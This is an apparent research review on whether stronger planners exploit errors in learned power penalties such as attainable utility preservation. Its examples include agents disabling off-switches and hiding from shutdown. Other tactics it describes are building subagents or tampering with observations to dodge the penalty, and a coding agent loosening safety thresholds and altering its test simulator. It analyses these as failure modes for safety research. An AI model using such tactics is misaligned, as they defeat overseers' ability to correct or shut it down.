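# Do stronger planners exploit errors in learned power penalties more?

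## Learned power penalties and how a planner can exploit their errors

In this literature, power means an artificial agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from its current state. A power penalty is a term that designers subtract from the agent's reward when its actions change its power. Designers use these penalties because reward functions are easy to get wrong. An agent with a slightly wrong goal does limited harm while people can still switch it off and correct it, but it may do a great deal once it can stop them.

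Nobody can compute an agent's power exactly outside very small environments, so a learned model, the estimator, estimates it instead, sometimes wrongly. The planner, which may be a search procedure, a gradient optimizer or a trained policy, selects the plan with the best score. Plans whose power the estimator underestimates score better than they should, so a planner that compares many plans will tend to choose them. Whether this gets worse as planners get stronger is an open question, because agents capable of stronger planning might also learn estimates accurate enough to offset this. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the planner's strength against a learned power penalty. Most of the evidence comes from other learned scorers, such as the reward models that grade language models' answers.

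### Attainable utility and the AUP penalty

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent acting over time. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. The action earns a reward R(s, a) and leads to a new state, which may be partly random. Later rewards count for less because a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.996, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 250.

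The Q-function of a reward function R gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and then acts optimally for R. The attainable utility of R in a state is the Q-value of the best action there, which is what the agent could get even if it isn't trying to. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 essay that introduced the penalty described below, compares attainable utility to the additional dollars a person could make within a year by acting optimally, not counting the dollars they already have. Averaging attainable utility over many reward functions gives a formal measure of power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) presents a version that subtracts the current state's reward before averaging, since power should cover only what the agent can still influence.

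Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, built a training signal on this idea and called the method attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designers choose a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may have nothing to do with the task, and assume that one available action, the no-op, amounts to doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

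where Qᵢ is the Q-function of the i-th auxiliary reward and the sum runs over all of them. The agent then trains on

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The weight λ sets how harsh the penalty is. Scale(s), typically the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, no-op), stops the result from depending on the arbitrary units of the auxiliary rewards. The penalty for doing nothing is always zero.

Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it counts gains and losses of ability equally. It therefore covers both ordinary side effects, such as breaking a machine the agent could have used to make things, and the acquisition of power. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent whose operators are about to shut it down. Hiding in the factory would leave the agent far more able to pursue every auxiliary goal than shutdown would, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalize hiding. In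 a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Alex Turner described the penalty as measuring how much the agent is changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals.

The auxiliary rewards can be random. In small gridworlds (toy environments in which an agent moves between squares), Turner and colleagues used 30 randomly generated rewards by default and found that as few as five were enough. They take this as support for the idea that attainable utilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together, which would let a few rewards stand in for power in general. However, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) offers a proof that no notion of power can both serve as a subgoal for a wide range of final goals and rank all the options an agent might face. The "true" power of a plan therefore depends on the choice of auxiliary rewards, and a different choice could change the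 order of some plans.

Relative reachability is a penalty similar to AUP, but it measures how reachable states are instead of how much reward is attainable. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) define the reachability of one state from another by how quickly the agent could get there. They penalize the average drop in reachability over all states, compared with a baseline in which the agent did nothing. Pushing a box into a corner incurs a larger penalty than pushing it along a row without walls, because it makes more states permanently unreachable. The paper also shows that attainable utility generalizes relative reachability under certain conditions. The values coincide if each state has its own reward function, which gives a reward of 1 for being in that state. The standard version of relative reachability penalizes only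 decreases, so an agent that escapes shutdown incurs no penalty for it. AUP also penalizes increases, which makes it more relevant to restraining power.

### From exact values to learned ones

In a gridworld with a few dozen states, an agent can keep a table of Q-values, with one entry for every state and action, and fill it in by trial and error. The agents in *Conservative Agency* explored at random for 4,000 episodes and then mostly followed their current best guess for another 2,000. Turner and colleagues prove that, with enough exploration, the tables converge on the correct values and so does the penalty. Each term of the penalty compares two Q-values, so if every Q-value is within ε of its correct value, the penalty is off by at most 2ε times the number of auxiliary rewards. Even in these small gridworlds, performance fell as γ approached 1, because Q-values that give more weight to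 distant rewards take more experience to learn.

The table becomes impractical in larger environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to SafeLife, a suite of games based on Conway's Game of Life, and described the change as going from dozens of states to billions. An agent can't visit billions of states often enough to fill in a table, so they trained a neural network to predict the Q-values, calling it a "stand-in" for the optimal Q-function. Relative reachability is even harder to scale, since a naive calculation needs a value for every pair of states.

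A network has to generalize to states unlike any in its training data, and nothing limits its error there. The network can underestimate a power gain either by underestimating what the agent could do after the action or by overestimating what it could have done after the no-op. Either error shrinks the estimated difference between the two, which lowers the penalty.

### Three plans

Suppose λ = 1, with the scaling term omitted and rewards and penalties summed over whole plans. The planner can use only the proxy score, which is the task value minus the estimated penalty. The true score is the task value minus the correct penalty.

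| Plan | Task value | True penalty | Estimated penalty | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

A planner that considers only A and B picks A. The penalty works as intended here, because B achieves more than A but gains too much power. A planner that also finds C picks C, which raises its proxy score from 4 to 7 but lowers its true score from 4 to 1. The estimator and penalty weight are the same in both cases, and the only difference is that the second planner considers more plans.

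Raising λ helps, but only a narrow range of values works. A beats B, whose penalty is correct, once λ exceeds 4/7. C's proxy score is 9 − 2λ and A's is 5 − λ, so A beats C only when λ exceeds 4. Above 5, A's score is negative and the planner does nothing. The designers would have to choose a λ between 4 and 5 without knowing that C exists.

The penalty is a sum of absolute values, so its estimate can't be negative, and an underestimate can never be larger than the true penalty. The penalty can therefore be greatly underestimated for a plan that brings a great deal of power, such as C, but only slightly for a harmless one.

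If a plan's penalty is underestimated by u, its proxy score is its true score plus λu. A plan that the planner prefers to another can therefore be worse in true score by at most λ times the difference between their underestimates. Here the underestimates are 6 for C and 0 for A, so choosing C could have lost as much as 6 in true score, and it actually lost 3. If no estimate is off by more than ε, the loss is at most 2λε, however many plans the planner compares.

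The word "anywhere" makes this condition demanding. Nayebi's 2026 paper *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* relies on the same kind of condition in its analysis of agents that accept shutdown and correction. One of the agent's five objectives is a form of AUP adapted to an agent that cannot see the whole state of the world. For the single-step case, Nayebi bounds the probability of a safety failure by a constant times the sum of the planner's shortfall from the best policy and four times the error in the learned objectives. This second error is a maximum over all possible histories, so a planner cannot find a history with a larger error, however much it searches. Ordinary training ensures only a low average error on the situations the agent has sampled, and that average can be low even when the error on a plan like C is large.

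### Errors in the estimate and loopholes in the definition

With exact Q-functions, C would have received its full penalty of 8 and the planner would have stayed with A. Some failures would occur even with exact Q-functions, because they come from what the penalty measures.

Turner and colleagues give an example in which operators will shut an agent down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The single auxiliary reward pays 1 for every step the agent stays on. If the agent disables the switch at the first step, its attainable utility is 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 when γ = 0.996. If it does nothing at that step, its attainable utility is γ/(1 − γ), or 249, because it could still disable the switch at the second. The penalty is the difference, which is 1. Compared with being shut down, disabling the switch raises attainable utility by 250. Every Q-value in this calculation is correct.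 In the corresponding gridworld, the agent with the one-step penalty disabled its switch unless λ was greater than 1.

Changing the penalty's definition fixed this failure. Another version of AUP used the same learned Q-values as the agent that failed, but it compared the two options after further inaction, nine steps into the episode. By then the idle agent is off and the disobedient one is still on. This version left the switch alone. Krakovna and colleagues point out that comparing at a single later step still misses effects that come after it, and they propose adding up the differences over all later steps.

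*Towards a New Impact Measure* lists other tactics of this sort. An agent might build a device that detects which goal it is pursuing and adjusts its observations so that its attainable utilities appear unchanged. It might set events in motion early to reduce a penalty it expects later, or delay the impact until after the period the penalty covers. Later critics added that an agent might build a second agent to keep the first one's measured abilities low.

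A stronger planner could plausibly find more of both kinds of failure, but the two kinds need different remedies. More data or a larger network might correct the estimate for plan C but would not fix the off-switch failure. Evidence that capable agents learn more accurate Q-functions is therefore reassuring only about estimation error.

### What "stronger" and "worse" can mean

A planner can be stronger because it searches more broadly, comparing more candidate plans before choosing one, as in the increase from two plans to three. It can also have gradient access. When the estimator is a neural network, the planner can calculate how small changes to a plan would alter the score and use this to improve the plan directly, instead of relying on finding a good candidate. A planner can also have a longer horizon, so that it considers plans that gain power later and applies the estimator to states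 further from the present one. These strengths need not go together. A system might sample thousands of short plans without computing a gradient, or refine a single long one.

The underestimate in the chosen plan might grow, the plan's true power might grow, or the overall outcome might also get worse. Discussions often conflate these three changes, which is easy to do in the move from A to C because they all happen at once: the underestimate rises from 0 to 6, the true penalty rises from 1 to 8, and the true score falls from 4 to 1.

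The size of the underestimate, the true score and the power gained can easily change in different directions. Suppose a still wider search, starting from C, finds plan D, with a task value of 9 and a true penalty of 7 that the estimator puts at 0. D's proxy score of 9 beats C's 7, so the planner switches to it. The underestimate has grown from 6 to 7, yet D brings less power than C and the true score has risen from 1 to 2. Suppose instead that the search finds plan E, with a task value of 30 and a correctly estimated penalty of 20. E's proxy score of 10 also beats C's 7, so the planner switches to E. The underestimate has vanished and the true score has risen to 10, but the agent has gained far more power than under C, because E's task value is high enough to outweigh even a correctly estimated penalty.

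Whether E counts as a bad outcome depends on what the penalty is for. If designers are willing to trade power against task value at the rate λ, the true score is the right measure, and E is an improvement. If they want to keep the agent's power below some ceiling whatever the task value, the true penalty is the right measure, and E is the worst of the five plans. The task value may also be wrong, since the approach is motivated by the worry that designers specified it badly. Turner and colleagues allowed for this in their gridworlds by scoring agents on a measure the agents never saw, which gave 1 point for completing the task and subtracted 2 for causing the side effect. An agent that caused the side effect to reach its goal scored −1, less than an agent that stood still.

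## The case that stronger planning defeats the penalty

Some AI safety researchers make arguments which imply that a learned power penalty will fail once the planner is strong enough, because a wide enough search will find a plan like C. They mostly write about imperfect measures in general. Applied to power, the argument has five steps:

1. The estimator makes errors in both directions, putting the penalty too high for some plans and too low for others.
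2. The planner selects on the estimated score.
3. Selecting the highest estimated score favours plans whose penalty the estimator puts too low.
4. A stronger planner selects harder, so it tends to end up with larger underestimates.
5. Power is useful for most tasks, so the most valuable underestimates are those that hide a gain in power.

### Why selection favours hidden power

*Goodhart's Curse*, an undated article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a general version of the first four steps. The name combines Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, with the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to fall short of that estimate. Yudkowsky stresses that the problem can arise just because the agent looks for high scores, among which overestimates are unusually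 common, without any ill will towards its designers. He expects the problem to grow with capability, because a more powerful system searches more options and can "find smaller loopholes, blow up more minor flaws".

Selection also favours options the agent knows little about. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an agent chooses among five actions worth $10 each, which it estimates with a typical error of $2, and five that lose $20 each, which it estimates with a typical error of $100. The errors are normally distributed with mean zero. If the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, it will pick a losing one about nine times in ten. A power estimator is likely to be least accurate for plans unlike its training data, and a stronger planner can come up with more of those.

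The absolute value in AUP makes this worse. Suppose there is one auxiliary reward, and the estimated difference between acting and doing nothing is equally likely to be 6 too high or 6 too low. A powerful plan with a true penalty of 8 gets an estimated penalty of 14 or 2, and 2 is the estimate that made plan C attractive. A harmless plan with a true difference of 1 gets an estimated difference of 7 or −5, so its estimated penalty is 7 or 5. The error always raises the harmless plan's penalty, but half the time it lowers the powerful plan's penalty by 6.

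In *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), the mathematician Scott Garrabrant argues that strong selection makes rare events common. A random draw from a standard normal distribution exceeds 4 less than once in 10,000 times, but the largest of enough draws almost certainly exceeds 4. The same applies to rare plans whose power the estimator misses almost entirely. If one plan in 10,000 is of this kind, a planner that compares ten random plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding one, while a planner that compares 100,000 almost certainly will.

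Garrabrant also shows how strong selection magnifies small errors in the target. Among ten random numbers between 0 and 1, the one furthest from 0.499 is about as likely to be near 0 as near 1, and changing the target to 0.501 makes little difference. With a very large number of draws, the number furthest from 0.499 is almost always close to 1, and the number furthest from 0.501 is almost always close to 0. *Categorizing variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) similarly ties the importance of these effects to how hard an agent optimizes the proxy.

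A planner would still choose a powerful plan only if power helped with the task. Since the estimated penalty can't be negative, a plan's score can never exceed its task value. If C's task value were 5 instead of 9, its score would be 3 and the planner would stay with A despite the error. *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (Turner et al., 2021) is part of a separate literature on the claim that power usually helps. That claim is most plausible for ambitious tasks, where extra resources or extra time before shutdown would achieve more.

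It is less certain that larger underestimates lead to worse outcomes. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse. He describes a case where a measure and the thing it measures have a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation. In that case, the highest measurement overstates the true value, but choosing it remains the best way to get a high true value. A stronger planner could therefore exploit larger errors and still get a better true score, unless the estimator has blind spots or other errors that this distribution leaves out.

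### The nearest plan without a penalty

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, also by Yudkowsky, uses as its main example an AI that programmers build to make people happy. As the AI becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty of 100 points. It then considers cocaine, and later a new drug that isn't on their list. After the programmers penalize forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug, the AI plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for heroin. Each penalty works until the AI can think of more options, and its next plan is close to the one the programmers just blocked.

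*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* offers a reason for the pattern. The agent probably chose the banned behaviour because it scored highly, so a similar behaviour that the ban doesn't cover is likely to score highly too.

Yudkowsky names three preconditions: the AI must search for ways to reach a goal, the domain must have too many nearby options for anyone to check, and the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. A ban on playing in the centre of a tic-tac-toe board has no loophole, because a programmer can check all nine squares.

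A power penalty partly addresses this problem by replacing the list of banned actions with a single quantity that should rise whichever route the agent takes to power. However, a learned estimator may detect only routes that resemble its training data, which would give the planner an incentive to find a similar route that the estimator misses.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments on Arbital that nobody is likely to build a system that maximizes one thing and rules out bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty, because the approach "looks totally doomed". He and Yudkowsky largely agreed that such a design would fail, but disagreed about whether advanced systems will maximize anything over a rich space of options. Yudkowsky expected they would, even if designers started from a different approach.

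### Actors that maximize a grader's evaluation

Alex Turner, who helped to invent AUP, argued in several 2022 essays against designs in which an actor searches for the plan that a grader will rate most highly. Such an actor optimizes the grader's evaluation rather than what the evaluation is supposed to measure. If the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, a plan that causes it to report an enormous number scores higher than one that produces a lot of diamonds. A planner that maximizes task reward minus an estimated power penalty has the same structure. Errors in the penalty estimate are therefore more dangerous than random noise, because the planner can raise its score by finding them.

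Turner argues in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* that designers don't need a perfect grader, because an agent's values needn't be robust to adversarial inputs if the agent isn't trying to maximize their output. Values can steer the agent's thinking, including which plans it considers. An agent that values learning would avoid anything likely to fool it about what counts as learning, because it would then learn less. If Turner is right, strong planning is compatible with imperfect values, but his argument doesn't apply to a penalty that changes the score the planner maximizes.

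Considering only two or three plans doesn't necessarily avoid the problem either. If the process that generates those plans was trained on the penalized score, much of the selection already happened during training.

### A theorem about fixed objectives

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the most formal version of the pessimistic case in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They model a designer, an agent and an environment that determines how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome. The designer can't write down the true reward exactly, so the agent gets a proxy. Both rewards are consequentialist, which in the paper means that they depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent produced it. An outcome may be a whole history of observations. The agent knows the environment perfectly and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

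Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference values. The contemporary value is the best expected result of a policy that contains no information about the environment or the true reward, such as an untrained neural network. A robot running such a policy would fall over and lie there harmlessly. The primordial value is the best expected result when a fully capable agent maximizes a reward function that contains no such information. That agent might rearrange the whole world to pursue an arbitrary goal. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two values.

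The paper assumes that random behaviour is safe, arguing that "catastrophic risk arises due to extraordinary competence rather than incompetence," and supports this with examples. A coding agent that acted at random on the software for an electricity grid would struggle even to get a code change accepted. A highly capable agent rewarded for reducing outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and then alter the simulator that tests its code.

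The main theorem gives a minimum for the information that the proxy must carry about the true reward if the agent is to avoid catastrophe. A simplified case in the paper shows where this minimum comes from. Each outcome is safe with probability q and attainable with probability p. The outcomes fall at random into 1/p groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy has to pick out a safe outcome reliably enough across all of them. For the agent to reach a safe outcome with probability v, where v is greater than q, the proxy must carry at least this many bits:

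(1/p) · [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the agent should reach a safe outcome half the time. The bracketed term is then about 2.3, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A person's choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 2.3 million such choices.

Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger totals for a real coding agent, because describing one outcome might take terabytes and the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The bracket grows only with the logarithm of 1/q, so totals that large require safe outcomes to be extremely rare.

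An agent of intermediate capability can do better than either extreme. Marklund and colleagues show this with an agent that starts from an even mix of the best uninformed policies and shifts towards those with higher proxy reward. The agent is penalized for shifting, based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the new mix has moved from the original. An agent that doesn't shift gets the contemporary value.

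Suppose the proxy is a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise. A small shift toward policies with higher proxy reward then helps on average, because the noise is unrelated to how good a policy is. With no limit on the shift, the agent always chooses the policy with the highest proxy reward, and the outcome is catastrophic if the proxy carries too little information. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. Their proof requires that the starting policies can differ in true value. It shows that a suitable proxy and level of optimization exist, but it doesn't give designers a way to find that level.

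### Whether a power penalty meets the conditions

Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective produced by modern industrial AI development, but an objective with a learned power penalty only partly meets their conditions. AUP compares each action with doing nothing, whereas a consequentialist objective depends only on outcomes. This obstacle is fairly minor, because if the estimator is frozen and the outcome includes a record of the agent's actions, the penalized reward is a fixed function of the outcome.

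A more serious obstacle is the theorem's condition that, given the true reward, the proxy contains no further information about the environment. AUP's Q-functions violate this condition because the agent learns them by acting in that environment. The violation matters because the theorem requires so many bits only when the proxy must prepare for outcomes that turn out to be unattainable. In the simplified case, a proxy that already reflected which group was attainable would need about 2.3 bits instead of 2.3 million. A real estimator would contain much less information about what is attainable, and one trained in a simulator and then used in a very different environment might come close to meeting the condition.

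The main theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about another. But a power penalty is supposed to generalize, for instance by treating all the ways of disabling an off-switch alike. A second theorem allows for groups of outcomes with the same reward, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of bits would still be enormous. Their argument covers the case where all outcomes in a group are equally attainable. But a broad group, such as all outcomes in which the agent stays switched off, may almost always contain something attainable, and the minimum number of bits then shrinks to a few.

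The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a learned power penalty must fail. Goldilocks' law gives that claim only limited support, even though a power penalty is also meant to restrain a capable agent. The proof restrains the agent with an exact KL divergence, so the planner has no estimation error to exploit.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) revise their earlier definition of catastrophe, comparing an agent's performance with two new reference values. The first is the value if nobody deploys the agent, and the second is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. In their gridworld example these are about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that scored 3.9 would have undone about half the benefit of the first over the second.

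The paper contains no theorem about capability or learned penalties, but it weakens the earlier argument. Marklund and colleagues now call it "problematic" to define catastrophe by what a maximally competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, because that depends on non-obvious facts about the environment. The primordial value defines catastrophe this way. The earlier inequality still follows from its assumptions, but calling performance near the primordial value catastrophic requires a separate argument that capable agents with arbitrary goals cause disasters.

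They also point out that the present state of the world contains information about what people want, because people have already shaped it. This is hard to reconcile with another condition of the earlier theorem, that the true reward is independent of the range of results the agent can bring about.

### An estimator that doesn't keep up

These arguments mostly hold the measure fixed while the planner improves. In the happiness example, the penalties stay the same until the programmers edit them. Marklund and colleagues say their theory covers objectives that designers specify once, before the agent learns about its environment. They suggest continually learning human preferences as a possible remedy.

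In *Goodhart's Curse*, Yudkowsky separates the agent's current estimate, the formal target it is estimating, and what people really value. He expects the estimate to converge on the target as the agent learns, which would tend to eliminate estimation errors but leave any gap between the target and human values. In AUP, the target is the penalty with exact Q-functions, so the off-switch loophole is part of that gap.

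The case against learned penalties therefore depends on the estimator staying fixed, or improving too slowly to keep pace with the planner, a premise its proponents rarely state. C beats A only while the estimated penalty for C is below 5. If an agent capable of finding C also had an estimator good enough to raise that figure from 2 to 6, it would choose A. The stronger planner would do harm only if it also found other plans that the better estimator still misjudged badly enough for the agent to choose them.

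## The case that estimates improve along with the agent

The main reply to the pessimistic case is that an agent able to find plan C may also be able to work out how much power C would bring. This reply has three versions. The first assumes that the planner and the penalty use the same world model, so an agent that foresees a gain in power when it plans also foresees it when it calculates the penalty. The second assumes only that larger and better-trained estimators make smaller errors. The third assumes that the estimator tracks its own uncertainty, so it could reject doubtful plans, and more reliably with more computation.

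### One world model for planning and for the penalty

The clearest example of a shared model comes from work on harm rather than power. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (Yoshua Bengio, 2024) proposes an AI that learns a probability distribution over hypotheses about how the world works. The AI uses this distribution both to choose actions and to veto any action that would cause serious harm under a plausible hypothesis. Both uses rely on the same neural network, with different inputs, so the planner can't act on a hypothesis that is unavailable to the veto.

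The same reasoning could apply to power. Suppose C works by taking over a data centre for the task. To predict that C is worth 9, the planner must predict that the agent will control the data centre, and an estimator with access to that prediction can take the gain in power into account. If the world model left the data centre out, C would look less valuable and the agent would have less reason to choose it. The agent could still gain power by accident, through a plan it chose for some other reason.

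The AUP agents described earlier, however, learn the Q-functions of their auxiliary rewards directly from experience, without a shared world model. A policy could therefore learn to use the data centre for its task before the Q-functions reflect the data centre's other uses.

Even with a perfect shared model, the agent has to search for a good policy for each auxiliary reward to estimate attainable utility. Suppose there is one auxiliary reward, and its best policy is worth 2 after the agent does nothing and 10 after C. After C, only one candidate policy in 1,000 achieves 10, and the rest achieve 4. The true penalty is 8. An agent that tries ten candidates has about a 1% chance of finding the best one, and otherwise estimates the penalty at 2, the underestimate that made C attractive. An agent that tries 10,000 will almost certainly find the best policy and estimate the penalty correctly.

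So a stronger planner would help here, provided the agent uses its planning ability to estimate the penalty as well as to plan its task. An agent that compares 10,000 plans for its task but only ten policies for each auxiliary reward could find C and misjudge its penalty, even with a perfect model of the world. Designers would be tempted to build such an agent because searching thoroughly for every auxiliary reward after every candidate action takes a lot of compute.

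### Smaller errors from better training

Bengio expects that a larger network and longer training could bring the learned distribution as close as desired to the correct one, without necessarily requiring more data. This is plausible in principle because the target is the Bayesian posterior, which follows from the prior and the data already collected. The Q-functions in AUP are instead supposed to match what the agent could really achieve, and more computation cannot replace missing experience of how the environment responds.

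Some errors in the learned distribution are also more dangerous than others. Slightly wrong probabilities are fairly easy to measure and correct, and giving implausible hypotheses too much probability mostly makes the AI too cautious. Bengio worries most about what he calls missing modes, plausible hypotheses to which the network gives almost no probability. Sampling from the network won't reveal them because it almost never produces them. They resemble the blind spots of a power estimator.

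Bengio suggests exploring hypotheses to which the network assigns low probability, and having the AI learn the theories people have already written down. It would then miss only theories that people had missed too. That would help with familiar routes to power, but a strong planner might find routes nobody has described.

Nayebi's theorems assume a limit on the largest error over all possible histories. The paper's abstract mentions only a limit on the mean-squared error, which is a much weaker condition. If one plan in 10,000 has its penalty underestimated by 6 and the other estimates are exact, the mean-squared error is only 0.0036.

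The other term in Nayebi's bound is the planner's shortfall from the best policy. Nayebi measures this shortfall by the true objective, so the term does not guarantee that a stronger planner is safer. A planner that switches from A to C does better on the learned objective and worse on the true one, so its shortfall grows. Even a planner that maximizes the learned objective perfectly can have a shortfall as large as twice the worst error in that objective.

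Nayebi's design does deal with plan E, whose large task value outweighed a correctly estimated penalty. It weights the objectives so that avoiding even the smallest possible AUP penalty matters more than any amount of task reward. Of the five example plans, this rule would reject A, B, C and E, which all have nonzero estimated penalties. It would choose D, which has an estimated penalty of 0 but a true penalty of 7. Giving the penalty priority therefore makes it more important that an estimate of zero is correct.

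The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of rounds grows. For an agent acting over several rounds, Nayebi multiplies the learning error by 4/(1 − γ), adds the planner's shortfall, and multiplies the result by a factor that depends on the weights and by the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, which has one term for each round. Adjusting the weights alone can satisfy the theorem's conditions only if γ is below 1/3, or lower still in some cases. Otherwise the designers must cap the size of the rewards. With γ = 0.3 and ten rounds, the sum is already about 73,000, so the bound would rule nothing out unless the errors were tiny.

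### An estimator that knows its own uncertainty

A cautious estimator doesn't have to be right about every plan if it can identify the ones it might be wrong about. Bengio proposes rejecting an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it will cause major harm. This rule rejects every action that the correct hypothesis predicts will cause major harm, as long as that hypothesis is among the plausible ones.

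*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this. The AI in the paper starts with a prior probability for each of a set of theories, one of which is true, and updates these probabilities as it observes the world. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and every theory ranked above it. The estimated risk of an action is the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives it.

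If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, with probability at least 1 − δ the AI never underestimates the risk of any action at any time. Unlike Nayebi's theorems, this result doesn't assume a limit on the worst error. A planner could compare millions of actions without finding one whose estimated risk was too low. The result concerns the probability of a harmful event, whereas a power penalty is a quantity. Designers could bring the two closer by counting as harmful any action that raises power above a fixed ceiling. This would also exclude plan E.

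The guarantee requires that the true theory has some prior probability and that the AI calculates the posterior exactly. It can also make the AI extremely cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested it on an agent that chose among ten actions with uncertain rewards, where a reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the episode. The rewards depended on ten hidden binary values, giving 1,024 combinations that were equally likely a priori. For a 95% guarantee, α would have to be below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 episodes per setting, agents with α close to 0 rejected almost every action and earned little reward, while agents with α close to 1 rarely rejected anything and frequently caused explosions.

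Nobody can calculate such a posterior exactly for a realistic set of theories, so the quality of the approximation depends on computation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a Scientist AI, a predictor with no goals of its own, "becomes safer and more accurate with additional computing power". Its training objective has a single best solution, and more computation brings the network closer to it. But the paper also argues that greater capability makes reward-maximizing agents more dangerous, because they become better at exploiting gaps between their objective and what people want.

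A learned power penalty might pair a Scientist AI that estimates power with an ordinary reward maximizer that plans against those estimates. More computation would improve both, but a guarantee that holds in the limit doesn't show which would improve faster. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues lists as an open problem how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

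In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) consider whether training could produce a predictor that leads to serious harm when deployed, even with a guardrail that checks its outputs. They argue that such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Few predictors would do this by chance, and training shouldn't favour those that do, because it never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

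They bound the probability of getting a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training, and the second is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If the share were one in a million and training increased it at most a hundredfold, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

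This argument doesn't cover the failure in plan C. Bengio and colleagues don't apply it to adversarial questions, the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, or harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. Searching for plans with a low estimated penalty is in effect asking adversarial questions, and a single honest mistake about C is enough for the planner to choose C.

Their training rule still matters for the shared-model version of the reply. If designers used the penalized reward to train one network that both chooses plans and estimates penalties, the network could earn more reward by underestimating the penalties. Sharing a world model is safer if the penalized reward doesn't affect how the network learns to predict.

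### When the estimates are exact

All three versions are about estimation error, so at best they could eliminate it. Alex Turner considered this limiting case in 2020, imagining an agent that can instantly compute optimal policies and attainable utilities. He first used survival as the auxiliary reward, giving the agent 1 whenever it is active. Survival seems a good stand-in for power because gaining resources and avoiding shutdown both help an agent survive. But a sufficiently capable agent might find a way to become much better at its own task without becoming measurably better at surviving. For example, it could build a machine that restrains it whenever it tries to maximize survival.

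Turner's proposed fix was to use the agent's own task reward as the auxiliary reward. An agent gains power in order to do better at its task, so a penalty on becoming better able to do the task should remove the incentive. The penalty can only subtract from the task reward, so the best penalized return can never exceed the best task return. After several further changes, the penalty became λ times

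max(E[V(s′) | a] − E[V(s′) | no-op], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, no-op))

where V is the attainable utility of the task reward, s′ is the next state and E is an average over what that state might be. The formula ignores immediate reward, so the agent can collect reward without penalty if its future ability stays the same. It also ignores losses of ability. In the off-switch gridworld, an agent with this penalty resisted correction only when λ was 0.125 or less, compared with 1 or less for the original penalty.

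Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, replied that the agent could build a subagent, a second agent that pursues the task for it. The agent programs the subagent to restrain it for one turn before starting the task if construction finishes on time, and to start at once if construction finishes a turn late. At each step, the agent can then attain the same task reward whether it keeps building or pauses for a turn, so the numerator is zero and building incurs no penalty. Once the subagent exists, the original agent does nothing, so its penalty stays at zero however much power the subagent gains.

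*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a similar case in a gridworld, where the auxiliary reward is for reaching a red button. The agent programs its subagent to do nothing for two turns and then act freely. Activating the subagent doesn't change how quickly the agent could reach the button, so there is no penalty. Comparing outcomes several turns later doesn't solve the problem, because the subagent can preserve the agent's abilities for as long as the agent follows the policy the comparison assumes. Comparing the present with a world where the agent had never acted does restrict the subagent somewhat.

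The essay argues that the problem arises because the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. Turner largely agreed, though he noted that earlier objections to AUP had turned out to be fixable. Better estimates would not help, since every attainable utility in these examples is correct. Greater capability might make the problem worse, because building and programming a suitable subagent takes skill.

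### Relative strength

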